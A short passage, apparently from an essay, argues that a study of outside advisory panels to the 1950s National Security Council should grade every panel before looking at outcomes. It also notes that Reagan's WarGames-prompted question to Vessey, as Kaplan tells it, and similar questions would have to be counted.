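A better study would start with a complete set, such as every outside panel that reported to the National Security Council in the 1950s, and grade each one before looking at what happened next. A study of this kind might also find more questions like the one Reagan asked Vessey in the *WarGames* story, since Kaplan mentions that Vessey had grown accustomed to them. Those questions would have to count too, including any that led nowhere.
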